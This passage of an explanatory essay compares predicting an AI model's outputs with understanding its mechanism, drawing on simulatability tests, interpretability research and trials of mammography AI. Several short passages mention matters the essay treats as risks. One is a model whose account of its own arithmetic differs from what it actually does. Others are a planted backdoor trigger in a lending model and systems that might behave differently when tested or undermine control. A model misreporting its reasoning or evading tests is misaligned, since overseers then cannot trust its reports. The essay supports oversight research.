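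A more realistic substitute would have to share people's limitations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated person who forgets thresholds, estimates instead of calculating, and gives up some accuracy to save time. Its average accuracy in the forward test was within about two percentage points of people's. But they fitted it to each participant's answers, so the result shows that it can imitate people whose answers are known, not that it can predict how new people will respond to a new explanation. Experiments with people can also cost less than is often assumed. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method in one scenario.

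### Passing the test without the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem with language models as test subjects. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. In one condition, the language model received only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. It still agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

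The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. A simulator that scored 70% must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. This is possible because mistakes are not random. If one model misclassifies a sarcastic film review, another may well do the same. Hase and Bansal's balancing stops people from succeeding with correct answers alone, but people can still make the same mistakes as the model.

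When Poché and colleagues added explanations, three of the four simulators predicted slightly better and one did not. One method described the concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most when the task was hard, as with texts whose emotions are difficult to tell apart. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, since this is easier than working out how the classifier behaves. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters that did not reason step by step, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

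This shortcut undermines raw accuracy scores more than it undermines Mayne and colleagues' results, because they subtracted the accuracy predictors reached without explanations. But an explanation can also make a predictor better at the task itself. If a model writes that a particular heart reading is a warning sign, a predictor may do better on the next patient because it learned something about heart disease. The success of borrowed explanations suggests this happens often.

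One remedy is to hide what the classes mean. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", a simulator can't solve the task from general knowledge and has to rely on the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut, label leakage, in which an explanation reveals the answer or the meaning of a label without describing how the model decides. They devised a deliberately empty explanation that only names the true class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It beat every real method they tested, because revealing what the labels meant let the simulator solve the task by itself again. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a phrase like "operates on patients" gives away the same information.

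Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including such an empty explanation in every test with hidden labels. If a real explanation scores no higher, its score may reflect leakage. They also recommend using more cases in which the model errs. A simulator that matches all of the model's correct answers and 40% of its mistakes would score 70% when half of the cases are mistakes, but only 52% when four-fifths are. The lower score leaves more room for a good explanation to improve it. Their other recommendations are to use unfamiliar or difficult tasks, compare several simulators, and report effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

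Tests with people need similar precautions, because people also bring their own knowledge. An experienced loan officer may predict a lending model's decisions well, including some of its mistakes, without having learned anything from the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues guarded against this by calling the mushrooms "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of edible and poisonous. A bank that tests its own staff can't disguise a loan refusal as easily, and would have to compare staff who saw explanations with colleagues who saw the same cases without them.

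## Understanding how a model works versus predicting what it outputs

A loan officer could predict every one of a model's decisions without knowing how the model reaches them, and a person could know exactly how a model works but be unable to predict its next output. The difference matters most when a model is used on cases unlike any that people have tried on it.

### Forecasts without a mechanism

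Suppose the lender keeps a table of every application its neural network has scored, along with the network's output. An employee can predict the output for any of these applications perfectly by looking it up. But the table doesn't show how the network combines income and late payments, and it doesn't cover new applications. The lender could predict the output for a new application by averaging the outputs for the ten most similar old ones. These predictions might be good for almost everyone, but they would still rest on resemblance to past cases, which may have little to do with the network's mechanism, the steps and internal parts by which it computes an output.

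*Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) discusses de Regt and Dieks's example of an oracle that predicts every observation correctly without showing how. De Regt and Dieks hold that the oracle would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions arise and to develop a feeling for what follows in particular situations.

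Stephen Toulmin's *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) compares Babylonian astronomers with the Ionians, early Greek philosophers. The Babylonians forecast events such as lunar eclipses from numerical patterns in long records, apparently without any idea of what moved the heavens. The Ionians had many ideas about what moved them but could forecast very little. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, retells the story with Greeks in general in place of the Ionians. One of their ideas was that stars were small holes in tubes of fire. Yet Pearl credits this habit of inventing models with leading Eratosthenes to measure the size of the earth, an experiment that would not have occurred to someone who only fitted curves.

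Historians dispute the Babylonian side of this contrast, disagreeing over whether the Babylonians had theories or merely fitted numbers to observations (Steele, 2025, *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*). *Analyzing shell structure from Babylonian and modern times*, a physics paper, finds no evidence that they understood how the planets move, and suggests that they separated their lunar data into regular cycles without knowing it. The Greek side is also imperfect, because the mechanism the Ionians had in mind relied on tubes of fire that don't exist, and it would have given wrong answers to most what-if questions.

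Knowing the true mechanism can be more useful than having only a fitted table, because it can help explain why predictions fail. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) notes that observations once departed substantially from tables based on Newton's law of gravitation. The observations were of Uranus, and astronomers used the same law to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. They found Neptune there in 1846. Someone with only a fitted table could have adjusted the numbers, but would have had no reason to look for a planet.

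### A known rule that defeats forecasting

A person can also know exactly how a rule works and still be unable to predict its output. One example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Someone who knows the rule, but knows the starting number only to one part in ten billion, can't say where the sequence will be after about 33 steps.

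Small errors grow quickly because each step doubles an angle. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so any error in θ doubles too. After 33 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2³³, about 8.6 billion, so an error of 0.0000000001 has become roughly 0.86, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

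Someone who understands the rule can still forecast the first few steps. They also know that for almost any starting number, about 20% of the values will fall below 0.1 in the long run and another 20% above 0.9. They can't forecast individual values further ahead, but they know why this is impossible. The example therefore shows only that someone can understand a rule without being able to make this one kind of prediction.

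It also applies only loosely to machine learning models. A trained network gets its inputs as exact numbers, so an engineer can find its output by running it. The closest parallel is a language model, which usually picks each word partly at random and then uses that word as part of its next input. One different word early on can lead to a different answer, however well someone understands the network.

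A person can know a model's rule without understanding it. For example, an engineer can print out all of a network's parameters and still not know how income affects the risk. For the rule 4x(1 − x), the insight comes from writing x as sin²θ and noticing that each step doubles the angle θ, which isn't visible in the formula itself.

### The argument from untested inputs

If an engineer can always run the model, it may seem unnecessary to know how it works. The main argument against that view has three premises:

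1. Two models can agree on every input that anyone has tested and differ on others.
2. A record of their outputs on the tested inputs cannot tell them apart.
3. Knowledge of their mechanisms sometimes can.

People who need to know what a model will do with new inputs have a reason to look inside it. Suppose someone secretly adds a line to a lender's logistic model that sets the estimated risk to 1% whenever the applicant's yearly income is exactly $61,237. If incomes are spread evenly over 150,000 whole-dollar amounts, a validator who runs 10,000 random applications has a 94% chance of never hitting that income, but anyone who reads the code will see the line at once.

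Models can differ on untested inputs whenever there are more possible inputs than tests, but how much this matters depends on which inputs the model will receive. If a validator tests 10,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 similar applications would trigger one. That may be good enough for ordinary lending, but it doesn't protect against applicants who have heard about the magic income, or against a change in who applies.

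Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, make a similar distinction for simulations of social behaviour. If people can compare a simulation's results with what happens, that comparison may be enough, but simulating a new intervention requires a plausible mechanism. For example, a barometer helps forecast the weather, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

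The premise about output records is true almost by definition, but it covers only records that already exist. Pearl distinguishes questions about what people see from questions about what would happen if they acted. Sales records alone can't show what doubling a price would do, because customers would react to the new price. A shop would have to run an experiment, which can be slow and costly, whereas an experiment on a model takes seconds. A validator who suspects that two models differ can search for an input that gives different outputs, and the main difficulty is knowing which inputs to try.

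Outputs alone may not identify the mechanism that produced them. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of how frog egg cells divide. A detailed model with 13 free parameters and a reduced one with three produce similar oscillations. In the detailed model, a wide range of production and breakdown rates for one protein can give a cycle of about 40 minutes, because changes elsewhere in the model compensate. Gelens and colleagues point out that when a model's predictions barely depend on most of its parameters, it can forecast reliably even if those parameters are wrong, so a good forecast is poor evidence that they are right.

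The premise that knowledge of the mechanism can help is the least secure. People check claims about mechanisms by making predictions, so it isn't obvious that these claims add anything to prediction. According to a checklist in *Position* (2026), a paper on evidence for misalignment in AI systems, researchers who make such claims should intervene, for instance by disabling part of the network, and measure a predictable effect. They can try only some interventions, just as a validator can try only some inputs. But interventions on internal parts provide extra evidence and can rule out accounts that fit every recorded output. Sometimes researchers can also deduce from the parameters what a network will do with every possible input, which no sample of tests can show.

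Another objection is that several mechanisms may fit one network equally well. Suppose two units in a network both encode the number of late payments, and either is enough to produce the prediction. An analyst who disables unit A sees no change and concludes that the network relies on unit B. A colleague who disables B concludes that it relies on A. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports a less contrived case, in which several incompatible accounts of tiny networks passed the usual tests. If the rival accounts predict the same output for every input, the conflict is harmless until someone uses one of them to decide which part of the network to repair.

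### Two ways to add

Nanda and co-authors gave the best-known example of a mechanism that researchers worked out from a trained network, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these pairs right but failed on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later, and quite abruptly, it began to get nearly all of the other pairs right.

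The trained network turned out to work like a clock. It converts each number into a position on a circle, combines the two positions as if turning a hand further round, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of this form:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the two inputs and k is a whole number that sets how fast the hand turns. The cosine equals 1 only when c is the right remainder. With a single k, some wrong answers would score almost as well, so the network uses several values of k, and a wrong answer that scores well on one scores badly on another. When the researchers removed the components for these values of k, performance collapsed, while removing the others did no harm.

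They also measured the clock mechanism as it formed, and found that it grew steadily during a long stretch of training in which accuracy barely moved on either the training pairs or the others. Two snapshots from that stretch would look much the same by their outputs, but measurements of the mechanism could tell them apart. This is good evidence that looking inside a network can reveal something its outputs don't. But this network had only one layer and did a single task with a neat mathematical structure, which made its mechanism unusually easy to recognise. Even for this task, more than one mechanism is possible. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes networks that solve the same problem by a different procedure.

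*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum's approximate size, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the model is asked how it got the result, its answer instead describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, and add the tens.

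A person who believed that description would also predict 95, and would be right about every other sum the model gets right, so a test of forward simulation would not expose the false account. Disabling the last-digit route could distinguish the two accounts, because the model should then give sums of about the right size with the wrong last digit, which nobody would expect from the school method. The evidence for the two routes is limited. The researchers traced them in a simplified replacement for the model, then checked parts of the account on the original, and they got satisfying insight from this method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

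### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If a mechanism can support claims about every input, the strength of those claims could measure how well people understand the mechanism. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

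A network of this kind gives each input some attention, which determines how much that input contributes to the output. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copy the number that gets the most. When the inputs are 5, 10, 20 and 21, about three-quarters of the attention goes to 21. The order of the inputs hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position did not change accuracy.

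The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is, without understanding any of this, is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who knows the mechanism can skip most of that work. Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways of constructing a proof, which differ in how much of the mechanism they use. Three of them show the pattern:

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
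|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Much more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding but guaranteed less, because a proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. An explanation that matches the network more closely leaves out less, so it loses less accuracy for the same reduction in work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at the explanation.

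The main obstacle is small irregularities in the parameters that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a researcher who doesn't know how they combine must assume that they all add to the error. This worst-case error grows quickly as a network gets more parts. For some of the proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero.

The measure is better than asking people whether they understand, because the length of a valid proof doesn't depend on how confident anyone feels. But it doesn't measure a person's understanding. A computer could find a short proof that no one can follow, and someone who can't prove anything could still understand that the network attends to large numbers and copies them. The guarantee of 70.2% is also much weaker than what a few thousand random tests would show about ordinary inputs. It is certain, though, which would matter more for networks with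 too many possible inputs to check.

### Networks of ten, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control, sets a similar but stricter standard. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. Several read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. For ARC, explaining such a network means deducing its accuracy from its parameters, without running it on samples.

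The smallest network trained for this task has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's researchers showed that it multiplies each input by a number and compares the results, using different multipliers in each of six regions. In four regions, the difference between the multipliers favors the correct choice. In the other two, the multipliers are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the inputs are almost tied. The researchers deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured.

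To decide whether this amounts to full understanding, ARC counts the surprising facts the explanation relies on, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Comparing the multiples takes 4 bits in the four easy regions and 22 in the two where they nearly match, which brings the total to 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no larger than the amount of selection that training needed to find the network. If the total is larger, part of the network's success still looks like a coincidence. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of selection.

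The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and reads three numbers. ARC could not fully understand a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 internal units do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the others have too many connections to separate. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. They therefore know one good way to do the task, but not how the trained network does it.

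Readers took up the challenge in a discussion titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*. One reader described four units well with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that disabling almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy. ARC's standard goes further and requires deducing such patterns from the parameters instead of observing them.

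These readers understand quite a lot about the network by everyday standards, and they would get credit for it on a less demanding test. But the network has only 432 parameters, while a language model has billions and can easily do the same task. ARC concludes that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand networks like this one with ease.

ARC later started a public contest to estimate the average output of networks with random parameters. It explained that running a highly intelligent system on many inputs may not reveal whether it would undermine human control, because the test may not fool the system. Contestants could use any method, though ARC expected the best ones to avoid sampling. The blogger jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that formulas based on the parameters lost the first phase. One team calculated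 that even a perfect version of the standard formula would have finished about fifth.

### Activations as a guide to behaviour

Most researchers who study the insides of language models aim for only a partial account of how they work. They use tools that read a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen et al., August 2026) tested whether such tools help predict a model's behaviour. The paper's system, CHIVE, finds strange behaviour in ordinary use and looks for its cause by editing prompts.

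CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time, and records how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed cause. Each investigation costs about two dollars.

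In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it said that the function returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. In the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and in the false ones by no more than 15. Another language model read the original conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. It did this with the conversation alone, and again with up to five queries to one of three tools:

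- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes in words what the activations at a given point represent.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

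| Model making the predictions | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and the result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with more queries or different instructions. Comparing the tools with the conversation alone is essential because language models can often predict one another's outputs without any explanation, as Poché and colleagues found.

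The tools' reports usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's reports stated the cause outright for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the conversation already showed.

Sometimes the reports were misleading. Gemma once filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user hadn't mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's reports mentioned many famous streamers, so the predicting model attributed the name to Gemma choosing a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The tools generally made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, its accuracy fell from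 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones.

Similar tools had done well in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked others to find it. Karvonen and co-authors think those cases were easier because such training leaves obvious traces. If a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, but the prompt also contains many things that have no effect, so the cause is harder to pick out.

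The study has important limits, most of which the researchers discuss. They tested only tools that read activations, and a method that traces connections between parts of the network might do better. They didn't allow the predicting model to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Anyone with access to the model can find the answer by making the edit, so the prediction task is a stand-in for questions that editing the model can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

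The tools listed what the model was representing, but a mechanism also includes how one thing leads to another, so the result doesn't show that knowing a model's mechanism is useless for prediction. It does undermine a common defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and co-authors took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

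A model can also learn to predict its own behaviour without looking inside itself. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the results of thousands of edits to its prompts, it became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at judging which edits would matter. But a Llama model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Qwen seems to have learned a pattern in the results, as the Babylonians did from their records, and the researchers found no sign that it used special access to its own workings.

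### Whether full understanding is a sensible goal

Results like these add to a dispute about what the study of mechanisms is for. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are too complex to reduce to a description that a person could grasp. Later that year, Nanda, who had helped decode the clock network, and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose problems that matter for safety, use the simplest method that works, and judge progress by measurable tasks. Leo Gao replied within days, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that full understanding was still worth pursuing.

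ARC published its tiny networks in response to this debate. It thinks the ambitious side has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding small ones. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet". But ARC wants algorithms to find and use these explanations automatically, and it describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". If ARC succeeds, a computer might guarantee how a network behaves without anyone understanding the network any better than before.

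In a similar debate in the philosophy of neuroscience, Chirimuuta argues that the models of the brain that predict best are no longer the easiest to understand. Older models of how brain cells control arm movements were simple, while the neural networks that replaced them predict much better but are opaque. Even if researchers wrote out a network's equations, Chirimuuta argues, the equations would have too many terms to be as intelligible as the older models.

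Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it can help people understand something else. They accept that the most accurate models may be harder to understand, but point out that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a complicated model can still help them do that. A bank can't use this defence so easily, because its validator needs to understand the lending model itself, including its complexity.

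How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on the question. A validator can discover that the lender's model treats an income of $61,237 specially by finding one line, but must account for the whole model to establish that it contains no such line. The pragmatic approach suits the search for particular faults. Ruling out every hidden fault requires something much closer to full understanding, which so far exists only for networks far smaller than any a bank would use.

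## Whether understanding a model makes trust better founded

A bank has to decide how far to rely on its model even if it can't rule out every hidden fault. People who want interpretable models often say they need to understand a model before they can trust it. "Trust" can mean feeling confident in the model, having good evidence for that confidence, or using the model sensibly, and any one of these can occur without the others.

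### Feeling trust, having grounds for it and relying well

A loan officer may feel confident in a model because its interface looks professional, or because she knows its formula. Lipton notes that people might feel more at ease with a model they understand even if understanding it served no obvious purpose. Trust is well founded when there is evidence that the model is good enough for its job, such as a validator's test results, and the officer may still feel uneasy when that evidence is excellent.

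A person relies on a model appropriately by following it when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 loan applicants will repay or default, and is right about 80 of them. Since there are only two possible answers, a loan officer who departs from a wrong prediction gets the case right. The table compares four hypothetical officers.

| How the officer uses the model | Right predictions followed (of 80) | Wrong predictions followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
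|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows 90% of predictions, at random | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Follows 80% of predictions, at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Follows selectively | 76 | 10 | 86 |

An officer who follows a wrong prediction relies on the model too much, and one who rejects a right prediction relies on it too little. The selective officer follows the model slightly less often than the officer who follows 90% of predictions, but makes 12 more correct decisions. Researchers therefore can't judge whether people rely on a model appropriately by how often they follow it. Accuracy can mislead researchers too. If an explanation persuaded the third officer to follow 90% of predictions instead of 80%, her accuracy would rise by six percentage points, but she would be no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones and would accept two more of the model's mistakes.

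Lipton argues that interpretability would serve no purpose if trust were simply confidence that a model will perform well, because a sufficiently accurate model would then be demonstrably trustworthy. But people may also want to trust a model to serve goals that its accuracy score doesn't measure. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Its forecasts may be accurate but not account for racial bias in the training data or the model's own part in a cycle of over-policing and imprisonment.

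People who hand over control to a model also have reason to care which cases it gets right. If it makes mistakes only where people do, they can expect to lose nothing by letting it decide. But if it makes mistakes on cases that people would have judged correctly, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person involved.

### The argument that testing is enough

Several philosophers hold, for different reasons, that evidence of a model's accuracy can provide much of what people expect from understanding it. Alex John London argued this for medicine in 2019, Maya Krishnan questioned the general need for interpretability in 2020, and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended trust in reliable but opaque medical systems in 2021.

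Someone who relies on a model needs its outputs to be right often enough for the purpose. Comparing its past outputs with actual outcomes measures this directly, whether or not anyone understands the model. A feeling that the model's reasoning makes sense is weaker evidence, because sensible reasoning can lead to wrong answers. If the tested cases resemble later cases, the model's record will carry over to them. A large, well-designed test therefore gives users all the grounds they need to trust the model, and understanding how it works adds nothing to those grounds.

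The starting premise suits a doctor who wants a correct diagnosis better than a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. The claim that results are better evidence than plausible reasoning has strong support in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it worked.

The weakest premise is that a model's past record will carry over to new cases. Schuster and Boge point out that nobody has a clear way to judge when the evidence is extensive and diverse enough to trust a given model. They mention that changing an image so slightly that people may not notice can drastically change a network's output, and that a network can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons, as the Covid-19 networks did when they relied on X-ray markers. Ordinary tests can miss both problems.

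### A trial that supplied the grounds

Breast screening in Sweden is a good case for the argument. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI supported the radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

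The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but it does rule out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

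*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes what the radiologists saw. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see from the start. One radiologist read each examination that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologists first read the images unmarked and then saw marks on suspicious regions, each with its own score. Their instructions were to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

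The radiologists received numbers and locations, but no account of how the network produced them. The trial gave hospitals good grounds for adopting the procedure even if nobody there understood the network. But it compared two whole procedures, so it can't show whether the marks helped or how well any one radiologist used them.

It does offer some evidence about over-reliance. A radiologist who trusts high scores too much will recall healthy women. In the earlier analysis of about 80,000 women, 1.5% of each group were recalled but did not have cancer, which Lång and colleagues took as a sign that the AI's advice had not biased the radiologists harmfully. A radiologist who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers, and the later figures on interval cancers show no sign of that. Lång and colleagues warn, though, that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much if studies keep finding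 it safe.

The grounds for trust are also specific to the trial's conditions. The trial took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year.

### When the new cases differ from the tested ones

A British study shows that a model's good past results may not carry over to new cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women who were screened in 2015 and 2016. The system detected more cancers than the first human reader, and it would have recalled 6.5% of the women.

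In 2023 the researchers ran the system at two screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. It now flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system was still about as good at ranking women with cancer above women without it. The threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall, had failed because the new scans differed from those used to set it. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

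The example supports the reply that tests cover only cases like those tested. A hospital that had relied on the old results alone would have called back far more healthy women than it expected. But the researchers found and reduced the problem by watching the recall rate, without needing to understand the network. Someone who defends testing can answer that an outdated test should be replaced with a new one.

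That answer works when errors show up quickly and do little harm before someone corrects them. Recall rates are visible within days, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. Kelly and colleagues also found that the rates varied a lot from week to week, which makes a gradual change hard to detect. Understanding can help by suggesting what to test. In the older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on its older one. Anyone who knew that the machine affected the scores would have had reason to check the threshold before using the system on new equipment. The machine may not have caused the change in 2023. The researchers also learned about its influence from test results, so understanding and testing are less separate than the argument implies.

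### Four experiments with apartment prices

Whether understanding a model helps people use it well is a separate question from whether their trust in it is well founded. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York using a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either all eight facts as predictors or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" versions), while others saw only its output. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-predictor and eight-predictor models gave the same rounded price, apart from one unusual case. Any difference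 in behaviour therefore had to come from how the model looked to participants.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally estimated the price themselves. People with the clear two-predictor model guessed its predictions best, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-predictor model did. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model itself, so following it more closely would have helped them.

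The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the three bathrooms contributed $1.05 million and the floor area only $726,000. The model had no interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, so a third bathroom raised the predicted price as much in a one-bedroom apartment as in a four-bedroom one, although few buyers would value it as highly in the one-bedroom.

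People who could see this coefficient were worse at correcting the mistake. Their estimates for the three-bathroom apartment stayed closer to the model's excessive price than those of people who saw only the output. For the real apartment, people without a model made the best estimates, followed by people with an opaque model and then people with a clear one. A second experiment with 750 people divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants, and gave much the same results.

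The third experiment, with 1,000 people, came out differently. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The clear two-predictor model and the opaque eight-predictor model again had about the same influence, as did the opaque model when the researchers labelled it a "human expert". But this time, people with the clear model were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people with the opaque one.

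Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may have distracted people from the odd layout, and people who had already estimated a price on their own were more likely to have noticed it. The numbers on the screen may also have influenced the final estimates. In the first two experiments, people made these estimates while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those with a clear model had guessed correctly that it would be high. Those with an opaque model had wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they saw a lower number. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw their own first estimate of the price.

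In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the models without first guessing their predictions. Half saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to its excessive prices than people with the opaque model. With the warning, people corrected the prices more, and the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. Since the harm persisted without the guesses, distraction seems the better explanation, although the warning also helped participants by telling them where to look.

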